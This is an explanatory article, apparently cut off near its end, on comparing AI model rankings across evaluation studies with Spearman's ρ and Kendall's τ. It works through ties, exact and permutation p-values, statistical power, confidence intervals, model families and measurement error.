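# Comparing model rankings across studies with different setups: Spearman and Kendall rank correlation in place of absolute scores

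## Why scores from different studies are hard to compare, and what rank correlation measures instead

A rank correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It equals 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other; a value near 0 means that knowing one order helps little in guessing the other. The two common versions are Spearman's ρ (rho), which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, and Kendall's τ (tau), which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Researchers who evaluate AI models use them because two studies often test the same models in ways that make their scores incomparable, but the order of the models may still be worth comparing.

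An evaluator typically runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items such as exam questions or programming tasks, and reports the percentage the model got right. That percentage depends on the model and on the setup, which is everything else in the evaluation. The setup includes the prompt wording, the test items, the grader that marks the answers and the sampling settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. If the model works as an agent, the setup also includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its text into actions.

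### How a setup moves a score

The grading rule alone can change a score a lot. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark once, then marked the same stored responses with three different rules for finding the final answer. A rule that took the last number in each response gave 90.37%. A stricter rule, which accepted only a number after a special marker, gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, often picked up an intermediate step instead of the result and gave 54.59%.

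For agents, the scaffold matters most. Switching it changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests. Some changes of setup have smaller effects. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on so few questions.

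Published comparisons often mix scores from different setups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly released language models. Of these, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under a single setup. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that in the SWE-bench Verified table in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, only the figures for two of Anthropic's earlier models are comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, attaches a warning whenever scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range between setups or between reporting parties. The warning shows that the scores differ, but not whether the models would rank in a different order.

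### Shifts and interactions

Suppose one study uses a harsher grader, which takes ten points off every model's score. The scores no longer match the other study's, but the order of the models stays the same. This effect is a shift, meaning that the setup changes every model's score by the same amount. An interaction is an effect that differs from model to model, so it can change their order.

Educational researchers have long made this distinction in generalizability theory, which splits the error in a test score by its source. If all the candidates answer the same hard question, it lowers everyone's mark alike and "their normative positions are not affected" (*Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*). The theory leaves such common effects out of the relative error, which matters for comparing candidates with each other, and counts them in the absolute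 error, which matters for comparing a candidate with a fixed standard. Absolute error is therefore never smaller than relative error (*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*). When we compare ranks between two studies, we compare only the models' positions relative to each other.

Plant breeders need to know whether the best variety in one field is also the best in another. *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize* lists four patterns that breeders distinguish when varieties are grown in different environments: additive, divergence, convergence and crossover. In the additive pattern, all varieties gain or lose the same amount. In divergence the gaps between varieties widen and in convergence they narrow, but the order stays the same. Only a crossover changes the ranking, so a breeder who suspects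 one has to test in every target environment.

The two middle patterns can be products of the scale. Percentages have a ceiling, so a change that improves every model's underlying ability equally will add fewer points to a model near the top. Suppose a better prompt raises the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the odds of right to wrong) by 1 for every model. A model at 50% goes to 73%, a gain of 23 points, and a model at 90% goes to 96%, a gain of six. This is an interaction on the percentage scale but a uniform shift on the log-odds scale. *Discourse on measurement* works through the same effect with memory strength and rates of recall. It is hard to say whether the "true" scale of a model's ability is percentages, log-odds or something else, but ranks avoid the question because no order-preserving transformation changes them. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models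 of infant looking times* explains that some order-preserving transformation can remove any interaction except a crossover, in which the lines cross.

The choice of scoring method can change language models' scores by different amounts and reverse their ranking. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, evaluators can have the model write out its answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters at a fixed position. Verma found that when the letter probabilities were read with a chat template (standard text that frames a user's message), the two methods' scores differed by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no constant correction could make them comparable. Qwen3-14B fell from 77.2% with written answers to 21.1% with letter probabilities, because the answer letter did not reliably appear where the scoring program looked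 for it. Mistral-7B scored about 51% on MMLU in a separate run, so switching from written answers to letter probabilities would move it from well below Qwen3-14B to well above it.

An interaction can also change the gap between models without changing their order. In a small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one scaffold tripled the gap between two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet still ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4o finished ahead of Haiku under two scaffolds and behind it under another, but with only 15 tasks, the noise was about as large as the effect. The consistency of model results across scaffolds varies widely by benchmark, from 0.151 to 0.852 on the reliability measure in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

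Comparing ranks removes the effect of setup differences that keep the models in the same order, such as a uniform shift in scores, but not the effect of differences that reorder them. A rank correlation below 1 means that at least one pair of models is ordered differently in the two studies, either because the setup favours one of them or because random error has swapped two models with close scores.

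### Spearman's ρ

The calculation uses only the n models that appear in both studies, called the shared models. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's r, computed on ranks instead of scores. Pearson's r measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. When computed on ranks, it measures how closely the two studies' rankings agree.

When no two models share a score, the ranks in each study are simply the numbers 1 to n, and the calculation shrinks to a short formula. Write d for the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² for the sum of the squared differences:

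ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The constants in the formula come from the variance of the ranks 1 to n, which is (n² − 1)/12 in both studies. The covariance of the two sets of ranks is that variance minus Σd²/(2n), and dividing the covariance by the variance gives the formula.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Study A and study B have tested the same five models, V to Z, under different setups.

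| Model | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 81 | 1 | 52 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| W | 74 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 66 | 3 | 41 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 59 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 40 | 5 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With n = 5, the formula gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Scores in B are 24 points lower on average, but the drop ranges from 18 points for Z to 29 for V and Y. Most of that unevenness doesn't affect the ranks. Only V and W trade places, because V had led W by seven points and lost ten more than W did. Since they are the top two models, the top-ranked model differs between the studies, even though the rank correlation (ρ) is 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if Y and Z had traded places instead.

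### Kendall's τ and ties

Kendall's τ starts from pairs. Among n models there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is either concordant, with the same model ahead in both studies, or discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / N

Five models make ten pairs. In the example V and W form the only discordant pair, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

If there are no ties, Kendall's τ gives the share of model pairs that both studies place in the same order. Every pair is then either concordant or discordant, so C + D = N, and the share is C/N = (1 + τ)/2. For the five models here, τ = 0.8 means that the two studies order nine of the ten pairs the same way. A τ of 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance.

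ρ is larger than τ here, as is typical when agreement is good, so a ρ from one paper can't be compared directly with a τ from another. The two also weigh disagreements differently. Suppose a third study puts V last and keeps the other four in order, and a fourth produces the order X, W, V, Z, Y. Each has four discordant pairs, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 for both. But ρ is 0 for the third study and 0.5 for the fourth. Because ρ squares the rank differences, a single model that falls four places lowers ρ far more than several that move by one or two. This makes ρ more sensitive to one model's rank changing greatly in a new setup. τ is the more direct measure of how often a head-to-head verdict would hold up.

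Ties need some care. They are common on short benchmarks, where two models may solve exactly the same number of problems. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the numerator of τ while N still includes it, and τ can no longer reach 1 even if the two studies agree on everything, ties included. Statisticians call this uncorrected version τ-a. The usual correction is τ-b, which takes the tied pairs out of the denominator:

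τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here T₁ is the number of tied pairs in the first study and T₂ is the number in the second. If V and W had instead both scored 52 in study B, nine pairs would be concordant, none would be discordant and one would be tied in B, so τ-a would be 0.9 and τ-b would be 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95. If V and W were also tied in study A, τ-b would be 9/√(9 × 9) = 1, while τ-a would stay at 0.9.

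Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, chose τ-b for this reason. They studied how many repeated trials an evaluator needs before a ranking of language models stabilizes, comparing rankings from few trials with a reference ranking. Their simulation deliberately gave two of the eleven artificial models the same true success rate, so the correct ranking contained a tie. Many published values of τ are τ-b, because the Kendall's τ function in SciPy, a standard software library for scientific computing, returns τ-b by default. τ-b equals τ-a when there are no ties, and it can be read simply as a share of pairs only in that case.

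When models tie, each gets the average of the places they occupy, so two models tied for first both get rank 1.5. Spearman's ρ is then Pearson's r computed on those ranks. The short formula with Σd² is no longer exact when there are ties.

### Ranking only the shared models

Studies seldom test the same list of models, so copying each model's position from the two published leaderboards can give a misleading ρ. Suppose study A tested eight models and ranked V to Z at positions 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8, while study B tested only those five and ranked them 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. In the short formula, the differences are −1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, their squares add up to 21, and the result is 1 − 126/120 = −0.05, so two nearly identical orders appear unrelated. Pearson's r on the copied positions is a more reasonable 0.93, but it still depends on three models that study B never tested.

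The right procedure is to remove every model that is missing from either study and renumber the rest from 1 to n, which restores the 0.9. This mistake does not affect Kendall's τ, because removing a model does not change which of two others ranks higher.

### What ranks throw away

Ranks don't show how large the gaps between scores are. In study A, model Y leads Z by 19 points and trails X by 7, but each gap becomes a difference of one rank. A 1-point lead that a rerun might reverse counts as much as a 30-point lead. This matters most when many models have nearly the same score, and is a good reason to report the scores alongside the correlation coefficient.

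Rank correlations also discard the absolute level of the scores, which often matters for questions of safety. Suppose the scores in the example are success rates on a test of dangerous hacking skill, and a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model above 50%. Four of the five models score above 50% in study A, but only two do in study B. The rank correlation of 0.9 doesn't help the developer decide whether X and Y need the extra safeguards. Even with ρ = 1, every model could fall below the threshold in one study and above it in the other. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* draws the same distinction for schools, where relative error matters for comparing two schools' standing and absolute error matters for comparing a school's score with a set threshold.

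Researchers who care about both the scores and the ranking report an error measure and a rank correlation. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a small part of the questions. They use the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error to measure how far the predicted scores are from the true ones, and ρ and τ to measure how well the predictions order the models. A method that overestimated every model by ten points would have a mean absolute error of ten points but a perfect rank correlation. The mean absolute difference between studies A and B is 24 points, which can't be worked out from ρ = 0.9 or τ = 0.8.

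### When Pearson correlation on raw scores is the better choice

Pearson's r on the raw scores is also unaffected by uniform shifts or rescaling. If study B had scored every model exactly 24 points lower than study A, or had halved every score, r would be 1. Unlike rank correlation, r depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. For the five models in the example, r is 0.94.

That makes r the better choice when the gaps between scores are informative and the two sets of scores have a roughly linear relationship. For example, an evaluator may want to replace an expensive benchmark with a cheap one and use the cheap score to predict the expensive one. The evaluator then needs to know how tightly the points follow the line and what its slope is, and ranks don't preserve the slope. When there are only a few models and their scores are precise, converting the scores to ranks also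 discards information the evaluator could use.

One distant point can determine Pearson's r. Suppose five models score 90, 89, 88, 87 and 20 in one study and 77, 78, 79, 80 and 15 in another. Pearson's r is 0.997, but the top four models come out in exactly the opposite order, so ρ is 0 and τ is −0.2. r is high because both studies separate the weak model from the four strong ones, while the rank coefficients are low because the studies disagree completely about the order of the strong ones. If differences of one point are within the error of the tests, that disagreement may not be real. A quick scatter plot of the raw scores shows whether r depends on one distant point. The other common problem for r is curvature. When one benchmark is so easy that the better models crowd together near 100%, the points bend away from a straight line, and r drops below 1 even if both studies rank the models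 in the same order.

Neither kind of coefficient says by itself whether agreement among so few models could be luck, which is the business of p-values and intervals.

Rank correlation can also compare rankings of datasets or test conditions. For datasets, researchers can train one model on each of several candidates and check whether small training runs rank them in the same order as large ones. For test conditions, Verma placed the same five worked examples in front of MMLU questions in five different orders, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Someone could repeat this with a second model, rank the five orders by accuracy for each model, and compute ρ or τ between the two rankings. The n would be five, the number of orders, even though each score is based on 1,000 questions.

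## What a rank correlation over a few models can and cannot show

Studies A and B put their five models in almost the same order, with ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.8. This is weaker evidence that the order doesn't depend on the setup than it may seem, because five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, and a few of those are close to study A's order by chance. The p-value is the probability that two unrelated studies would agree at least this strongly. For a handful of models, it can be found by counting the possible orders that agree this well.

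### Counting the orderings

The null hypothesis is that the two studies' rankings are unrelated. If so, study B was equally likely to produce any of the 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, whatever order study A produced. The exact p-value is the share of those 120 orders that agree with study A's order at least as well as the observed one.

Of the 120 possible orders of five models, one matches A completely. Four more have ρ = 0.9. That value requires Σd² = 2, so two neighbours must have swapped places, and five models have four pairs of neighbours. Every other order has ρ = 0.8 or less. Five of the 120 orders therefore have ρ of at least 0.9, so p = 5/120 = 0.042. Lane lists the same five orders in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook.

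This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only positive agreement. A two-sided p-value also counts the five orders that are equally far from chance in the other direction, nearly the reverse of A's, so p = 10/120 = 0.083. Kendall's τ gives the same p-value, since the same ten orders have τ of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. By the usual threshold of p ≤ 0.05, the five-model result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers chose it in advance and would treat a reversed order the same as no relation. Switching to it after seeing the data halves the p-value without adding evidence.

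Perfect agreement has the smallest possible two-sided p-value, 2/n!, because only one order matches A and only one reverses it.

| Shared models (n) | Possible orders | Smallest two-sided p | Lowest ρ with two-sided p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 0.74 |
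| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.0000006 | 0.65 |

With only four models, a two-sided test can never give a p-value below 0.05, however well the studies agree. With five, the two rankings must match exactly to get below that threshold.

### Why the usual formula misleads

Much software doesn't count orders. It converts ρ into a t statistic,

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and looks up the p-value in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.9 and n = 5, t is 3.58 and the two-sided p-value is 0.037. That is less than half the exact value of 0.083, and it falls on the other side of 0.05.

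The t distribution is a smooth curve that fits well when n is large. With five models, ρ can take only 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and one order in 60 is either a perfect match or a perfect reversal. The smooth curve puts too little probability on these extremes. At ρ = 1 the formula fails because 1 − ρ² is zero, which makes t infinite and p equal to 0. If two studies rank three models in the same order, for example, the formula gives p = 0, but the correct value is 0.33.

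Sources differ on how many items the formula needs. SciPy's documentation calls its p-value for ρ accurate only above 500 observations, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting missing benchmark scores, treats a few dozen as enough. For a test at the 5% level, even ten may be enough. In the simulations in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020), the t test gave a false positive 4.98% of the time on unrelated, normally distributed data with n = 10. But the formula can still put a p-value on the wrong side of 0.05 when the exact value is close to it. Savicky's manual, *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, has an example with ten items and ρ = 0.64, where the exact two-sided p-value is 0.054 and the t formula gives 0.048.

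### What software reports, and how to run a permutation test

SciPy's older Spearman function, `spearmanr`, always uses the t formula, while its Kendall function counts orders by default when the sample is small and has no ties. For the five-model example, the two functions return p-values of 0.037 for ρ and 0.083 for τ. The entire difference comes from the t formula's approximation, but a researcher could easily take it to mean that τ is the stricter measure.

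The statistics language R handles small samples better. Its test for ρ is exact below ten items and uses a more refined approximation, an Edgeworth series, from ten upwards (R Documentation, *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*). Simcha (2009) complained in a bug report, *cor.test(method = spearman, exact = TRUE) not exact (PR#14095)*, that R uses the approximation even when the user asks for an exact value. For ten items in perfect agreement, R returned a one-sided p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the true value is 1/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. An error that far out in the tail rarely changes a conclusion. Savicky's R package has the exact distribution for up to 22 items.

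R computes an exact p-value for Kendall's τ when there are fewer than 50 items and no ties. This matters in an example from its manual, which compares two quality measures for nine lots of canned tuna. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.060, but the large-sample approximation gives 0.048, which falls below the usual 0.05 threshold.

A permutation test does the counting by computer and also works with ties. The researcher computes ρ for the real data, then keeps study A's scores in place, shuffles study B's scores among the models and computes ρ again. The two-sided p-value is the share of shuffles in which ρ is at least as far from zero as it is in the real data. With up to about nine models, a computer can try every possible order. SciPy's newer function runs this test with `spearmanrho(x, y, method=PermutationMethod())`. In the documentation's example, which has five items and one tie, this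 raises the p-value from 0.089 to 0.133.

Twelve models can be ordered in 479 million ways, so researchers usually test a random sample of shuffles rather than every order. To calculate the p-value, they should add one to both the number of shuffles that match or beat the real result and the total number of shuffles, as Mrkvička and Radimský (2026) do in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*. The real order is one of the possible orders, and counting it prevents a p-value of exactly zero. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared 12 models' ranking on a benchmark with their ranking at predicting the results of real changes in a company. It found ρ = 0.92, with a one-sided p of 0.0002 from 10,000 shuffles.

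### What the p-value tests

A small p-value is evidence against the idea that the two orders are unrelated. Few people believed that idea anyway, since almost any two sensible tests will place a strong model above a weak one. Rejecting it doesn't show that the orders are the same, or even close. With 30 models, ρ = 0.4 has a p-value of about 0.03, yet two studies with that correlation typically disagree on the order of more than a third of all pairs. As the number of models grows, weaker agreement becomes statistically significant.

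A large p-value doesn't show that the studies disagree. Four models in exactly the same order give p = 0.083, which is above 0.05 only because there are so few models. SciPy's tutorial *Spearman correlation coefficient* notes that the test cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis. A paper that reports "no significant correlation" over five models has therefore ruled out very little. If ρ was 0.8 (two-sided p = 0.133), for example, the data would fit a strong relation better than no relation.

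The p-value tests only a narrow hypothesis, so the size of ρ, its confidence interval and the list of models that changed places are usually more informative. It helps to print the two rankings side by side, which takes five lines for five models.

### Uncorrelated but not independent

The null hypothesis in a permutation test is independence, meaning that a model's rank in one study carries no information about its rank in the other. A true correlation of zero is a weaker condition. For example, if half the models in a large population keep their order when the setup changes and the other half reverse it, the two halves cancel and the correlation is zero, but the ranks are far from independent.

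Yu and Hutson simulated such a population by mixing two groups with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9. They ran one-sided tests at the 5% level, so a sound test of zero correlation should have rejected about 5% of the time. The t test rejected 9.4% of the time with ten observations and 9.5% with 200, and the ordinary permutation test rejected 9.2% and 9.5% of the time. When they spread the points evenly over a circle, the t test rejected only 1.2% of the time with ten observations and 0.2% with 200. More data doesn't correct either error. The permutation test shuffles the data, which removes every kind of dependence, so it reproduces how much ρ varies when the variables are independent. When they are dependent but uncorrelated, ρ can vary more or less than that.

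They fix this by dividing ρ by an estimate of its standard error and recomputing both after each shuffle. In the mixed population, this studentized test rejected the null hypothesis 5.7% of the time at n = 10 and 4.9% at n = 200. They also tried the tests on the activity of two genes in 18 breast cancer samples, where ρ was 0.41. The ordinary permutation test gave a one-sided p of 0.033 and the studentized one 0.081. With all of the roughly 1,200 samples in the database, most of the tests gave p-values above 0.5, so the correlation in the small sample probably arose by chance.

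For rankings of AI models, the ordinary permutation test remains an exact test of whether the orders are related at all. But a rejection doesn't prove a positive correlation in a mixed set of models, where some gain from the new setup and others lose. Yu and Hutson tried no sample smaller than ten, so their results don't show how well the studentized test works with five or six models.

### Statistical power

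The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a relation of a given strength. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), which presents a method for predicting how well image classifiers will work on new kinds of images, uses simulation to estimate the power of the two-sided Spearman test at the 5% level.

| Models | True correlation 0.5 | True correlation 0.7 | True correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
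| 27 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 44 | 0.87 | 0.997 | above 0.999 |

Even with 27 models, a significance test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about one time in three, and comparisons between studies often have far fewer models. With ten models, ρ must reach 0.65 to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the test would then detect a true correlation of 0.7 around half the time and a true correlation of 0.5 less than a third of the time.

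Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With five models, the only significant positive value of ρ is 1, and with six the lowest is 0.89. If researchers published five-model comparisons only when they were significant and positive, every published ρ would equal 1, whatever the true correlation. This is a reason to distrust a collection of high correlations from tiny samples, and to report nonsignificant ones too.

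### Intervals for ρ

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The most common recipe comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It stretches the scale near ±1 by converting ρ to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

which varies roughly normally, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back. For ρ = 0.9 and n = 5, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.71, so the ends are 0.09 and 2.86 on the stretched scale. Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. In other words, the true correlation could be almost anything positive.

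Even that interval is probably too narrow. It excludes zero, although the exact two-sided test doesn't reject zero at the 5% level. The standard error 1/√(n − 3) suits Pearson's r, and ranks need a somewhat larger one. A common correction for ranks uses √(1.06/(n − 3)), which moves the lower end of the interval to 0.05. Another published correction replaces 1.06 with 1 + ρ²/2, which moves the lower end to −0.17. In *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) explain that the usual corrections rely on normally distributed data and cite earlier work that found them inaccurate. They derive better variance estimates and supply them in an R package, which is useful because R's standard function gives an interval only for Pearson's r. But their theory is also for large samples, so it offers little help with five models.

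Confidence intervals shrink slowly as models are added. By Fisher's method, an observed ρ of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.98 with ten models, 0.76 to 0.96 with 20 and 0.80 to 0.95 with 30. Weaker correlations have much wider intervals. In simulations with samples of ten and true correlations of 0.5 or less, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that nearly all the methods tested gave intervals with an average width of more than 1, over half the range from −1 to 1.

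The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the standard error. To bootstrap over models, a researcher draws n models at random from the n shared ones, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, computes ρ for each draw, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. For studies A and B, the interval is about 0.11 to 1.

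With so few models, the interval depends on a single pair. V and W are the only models that traded places, and 58% of the draws omit at least one of them, so ρ is 1. (A draw can also contain five copies of one model, which leaves ρ undefined, but this happens less than once in 500 draws.) If the two studies had agreed perfectly, every draw would give ρ = 1 and the interval would run from 1 to 1, which would suggest complete certainty from five models. Fisher's method cannot produce an interval in that case because z is infinite.

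The bootstrap is more useful with a few dozen models, though the intervals can still be wide. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable language models tended to make worse forecasts on long-range questions about a simulated strategy game, with ρ = −0.42 over 28 models and a bootstrap interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The inverse relation could therefore be strong or close to zero. Intervals can be much narrower when the correlation is very high. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a reduced version of several search benchmarks, reports an interval of 0.88 to 0.997 for its agreement with one of the full benchmarks over 19 models.

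A reader also needs to know whether the researchers resampled models or test items. Resampling models shows how ρ might change with a different selection of models, while resampling test items shows the effect of random error in each score. *RehearsalBench* kept the benchmark ranking fixed in its bootstrap, so its interval excludes uncertainty in the benchmark scores.

A quick check that needs no theory is to recompute ρ with each model left out in turn. In the five-model example, ρ rises to 1 when either V or W is left out and falls to 0.8 when any other model is. Mahbub and Biswas did this with their much larger sets of models and found that removing any single model changed ρ by at most 0.026.

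### Models from the same family

All of these methods treat the models as independent evidence, but a list of ten models may contain three sizes of one family and two releases of another. Models in the same family share training data and methods, so their ranks tend to rise and fall together when the setup changes.

Suppose two studies test the same 20 models, ten from a strong family and ten from a weak one. Both studies rank every strong model above every weak one, but their orders within each family are unrelated. Spearman's ρ will still average about 0.75, and a permutation test over the 20 models will usually give a p-value below 0.001. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the families. The p-value is wrong here because it treats all 20! orders of the models as equally likely, when the comparison is really between two families, which can be ordered in only two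 ways.

Mahbub and Biswas compared their score for image classifiers with a measure of how sharply each classifier's output reacts to small changes in the image. Over all the classifiers, ρ was 0.55 (p < 0.001), but it was 0.24 (p = 0.40) among convolutional networks, an older design, and 0.18 (p = 0.50) among transformers and other newer designs. They conclude that differences between the two families produced the pooled correlation. That is plausible, but each family had too few members to rule out a moderate correlation within it.

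Merrill and colleagues checked their result for this problem in several ways. The inverse relation held when they dropped each model provider in turn, when they kept only one model from each line of releases, and when they adjusted statistically for the provider. They also found it within single providers, where differences between companies cannot explain it, both among ten OpenAI models (p = 0.008) and among Anthropic's models.

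If a comparison has enough families, a researcher can also shuffle or resample whole families instead of single models. This accounts for similarities between models in the same family, but it reduces statistical power. Ten models from four families then provide about as much evidence as four models, and a two-sided permutation test on four models cannot reach p < 0.05.

### Testing many correlations at once

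A paper may compare its model ranking with 20 others, or compute a separate correlation for each of 20 subjects. If none of the correlations were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

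With five models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/60, so with four or more tests no result can be significant after either of these corrections, even if all the rankings match perfectly. With six models, a perfect match can still be significant with up to 18 tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* corrected for 16 hypotheses, but each correlation used at least 25 items, so a strong relation could still be significant.

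The correction has to cover every test the researchers ran, including those they left out of the paper. It is often better to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the correlation of overall scores, and present the rest as descriptive results.

### Chance thresholds for very small rankings

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) openly addressed the problem of very short rankings in *Science Prediction Universe*. In their benchmark, an AI agent reads descriptions of real laboratory experiments, such as one chemical reaction run with 13 different additives, and ranks them by outcome. The score is Spearman's ρ between the agent's ranking and the measured one, averaged over groups if a task has several. The agent ranks experiments instead of models, but ρ is calculated the same way. The smallest tasks have four experiments, and the largest has 362.

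For each task, Tu and colleagues generated 4,000 random rankings, scored them like real submissions and took the 95th percentile as the threshold an agent must exceed to beat random guessing at the 5% level. The median threshold over the 100 public tasks was 0.44, but for the 17 tasks with fewer than seven experiments it was between 0.71 and 0.80. Counting the possible orders for a single ranking of five items gives a similar figure. The 95th percentile is 0.8, so only ρ = 0.9 or 1 exceeds it.

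A score of 0.6 can therefore be good evidence of skill on a task with 20 experiments and no evidence on a task with five. Tu and colleagues report that the best agents had an average score of 0.4 to 0.5 but beat the chance threshold on only about half of their tasks. Studies that compare model rankings could likewise print the chance threshold for their n next to each ρ.

Several small comparisons can together establish a relation that none of them could show alone, as long as they are independent and the researchers include all of them. In their results, for example, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat the threshold only six times on 16 unpublished tasks, but its mean score of 0.32 over the whole set was clearly better than random guessing (p = 0.0003 after Holm's correction).

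### Comparing two correlations

A reader may want to know which of two setups agrees better with a third. Suppose study A's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with study B's and 0.7 with study C's, over the same ten models. Testing each correlation against zero and comparing the p-values would be a mistake, since one can be significant and the other not when the two are almost equal. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap would also be a mistake, because both correlations use the same models and the same scores from A.

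The classical test, by Hotelling and Williams, accounts for this overlap using the correlation between B and C. If that correlation is 0.7, the version that Mrkvička and Radimský describe gives t = 1.6 with seven degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.15. A gap between 0.9 and 0.7 over ten models could therefore easily be due to chance. The test was designed for Pearson's r and normally distributed data, so the p-value is only a guide for ranks.

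Mrkvička and Radimský simulated data that were far from normal. With 30 observations and a heavily skewed target variable, the classical test on Pearson's r falsely found a difference in 11 to 13% of cases instead of 5%. A permutation test that shuffles B and C separately destroys the link between them, so it found differences too rarely, and almost never when the link was strong. For Kendall's τ, a bootstrap that keeps each item's scores together had a false-positive rate closer to 5%, but the rate was too low in small samples.

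They propose swapping ranks instead of shuffling them. For each model, a coin toss decides whether its ranks in B and C trade places. The test then recalculates both correlations with A and the difference between them. The p-value is the share of coin-toss patterns that give a difference at least as large as the real one. In their simulations, this kept false positives near 5%. The test assumes that B and C are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than equal correlations with A. Swapping ranks for only some of the models can also leave two of them with the same rank, so the calculation has to allow for ties.

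This test also has a minimum p-value. Five models have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, and swapping all five only reverses the sign of the difference, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.063. At least six models are needed to show, at the 5% level, that one setup agrees better with A than another does.

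## How measurement error lowers agreement between two rankings

Every score has random error, because a test has a limited number of questions and many models answer differently from run to run. Two studies of the same ability will therefore order some pairs of models differently by chance, even if the setup has no effect on the order. This lowers the rank correlation between the studies. Adding more models makes the correlation more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the error. The noise ceiling is the highest rank correlation to expect between two studies that measure the same thing, given the random error in their scores.

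### How often two studies agree on a pair

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 60% and 62%, meaning the accuracies they would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A study tests each model on 500 questions. Each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, where p is its true accuracy. The gap between the two measured accuracies has a standard error of 3.1 points, because both models' errors contribute to it. The true gap of 2 points is only 0.65 standard errors, so the better model scores higher with probability q = 0.74.

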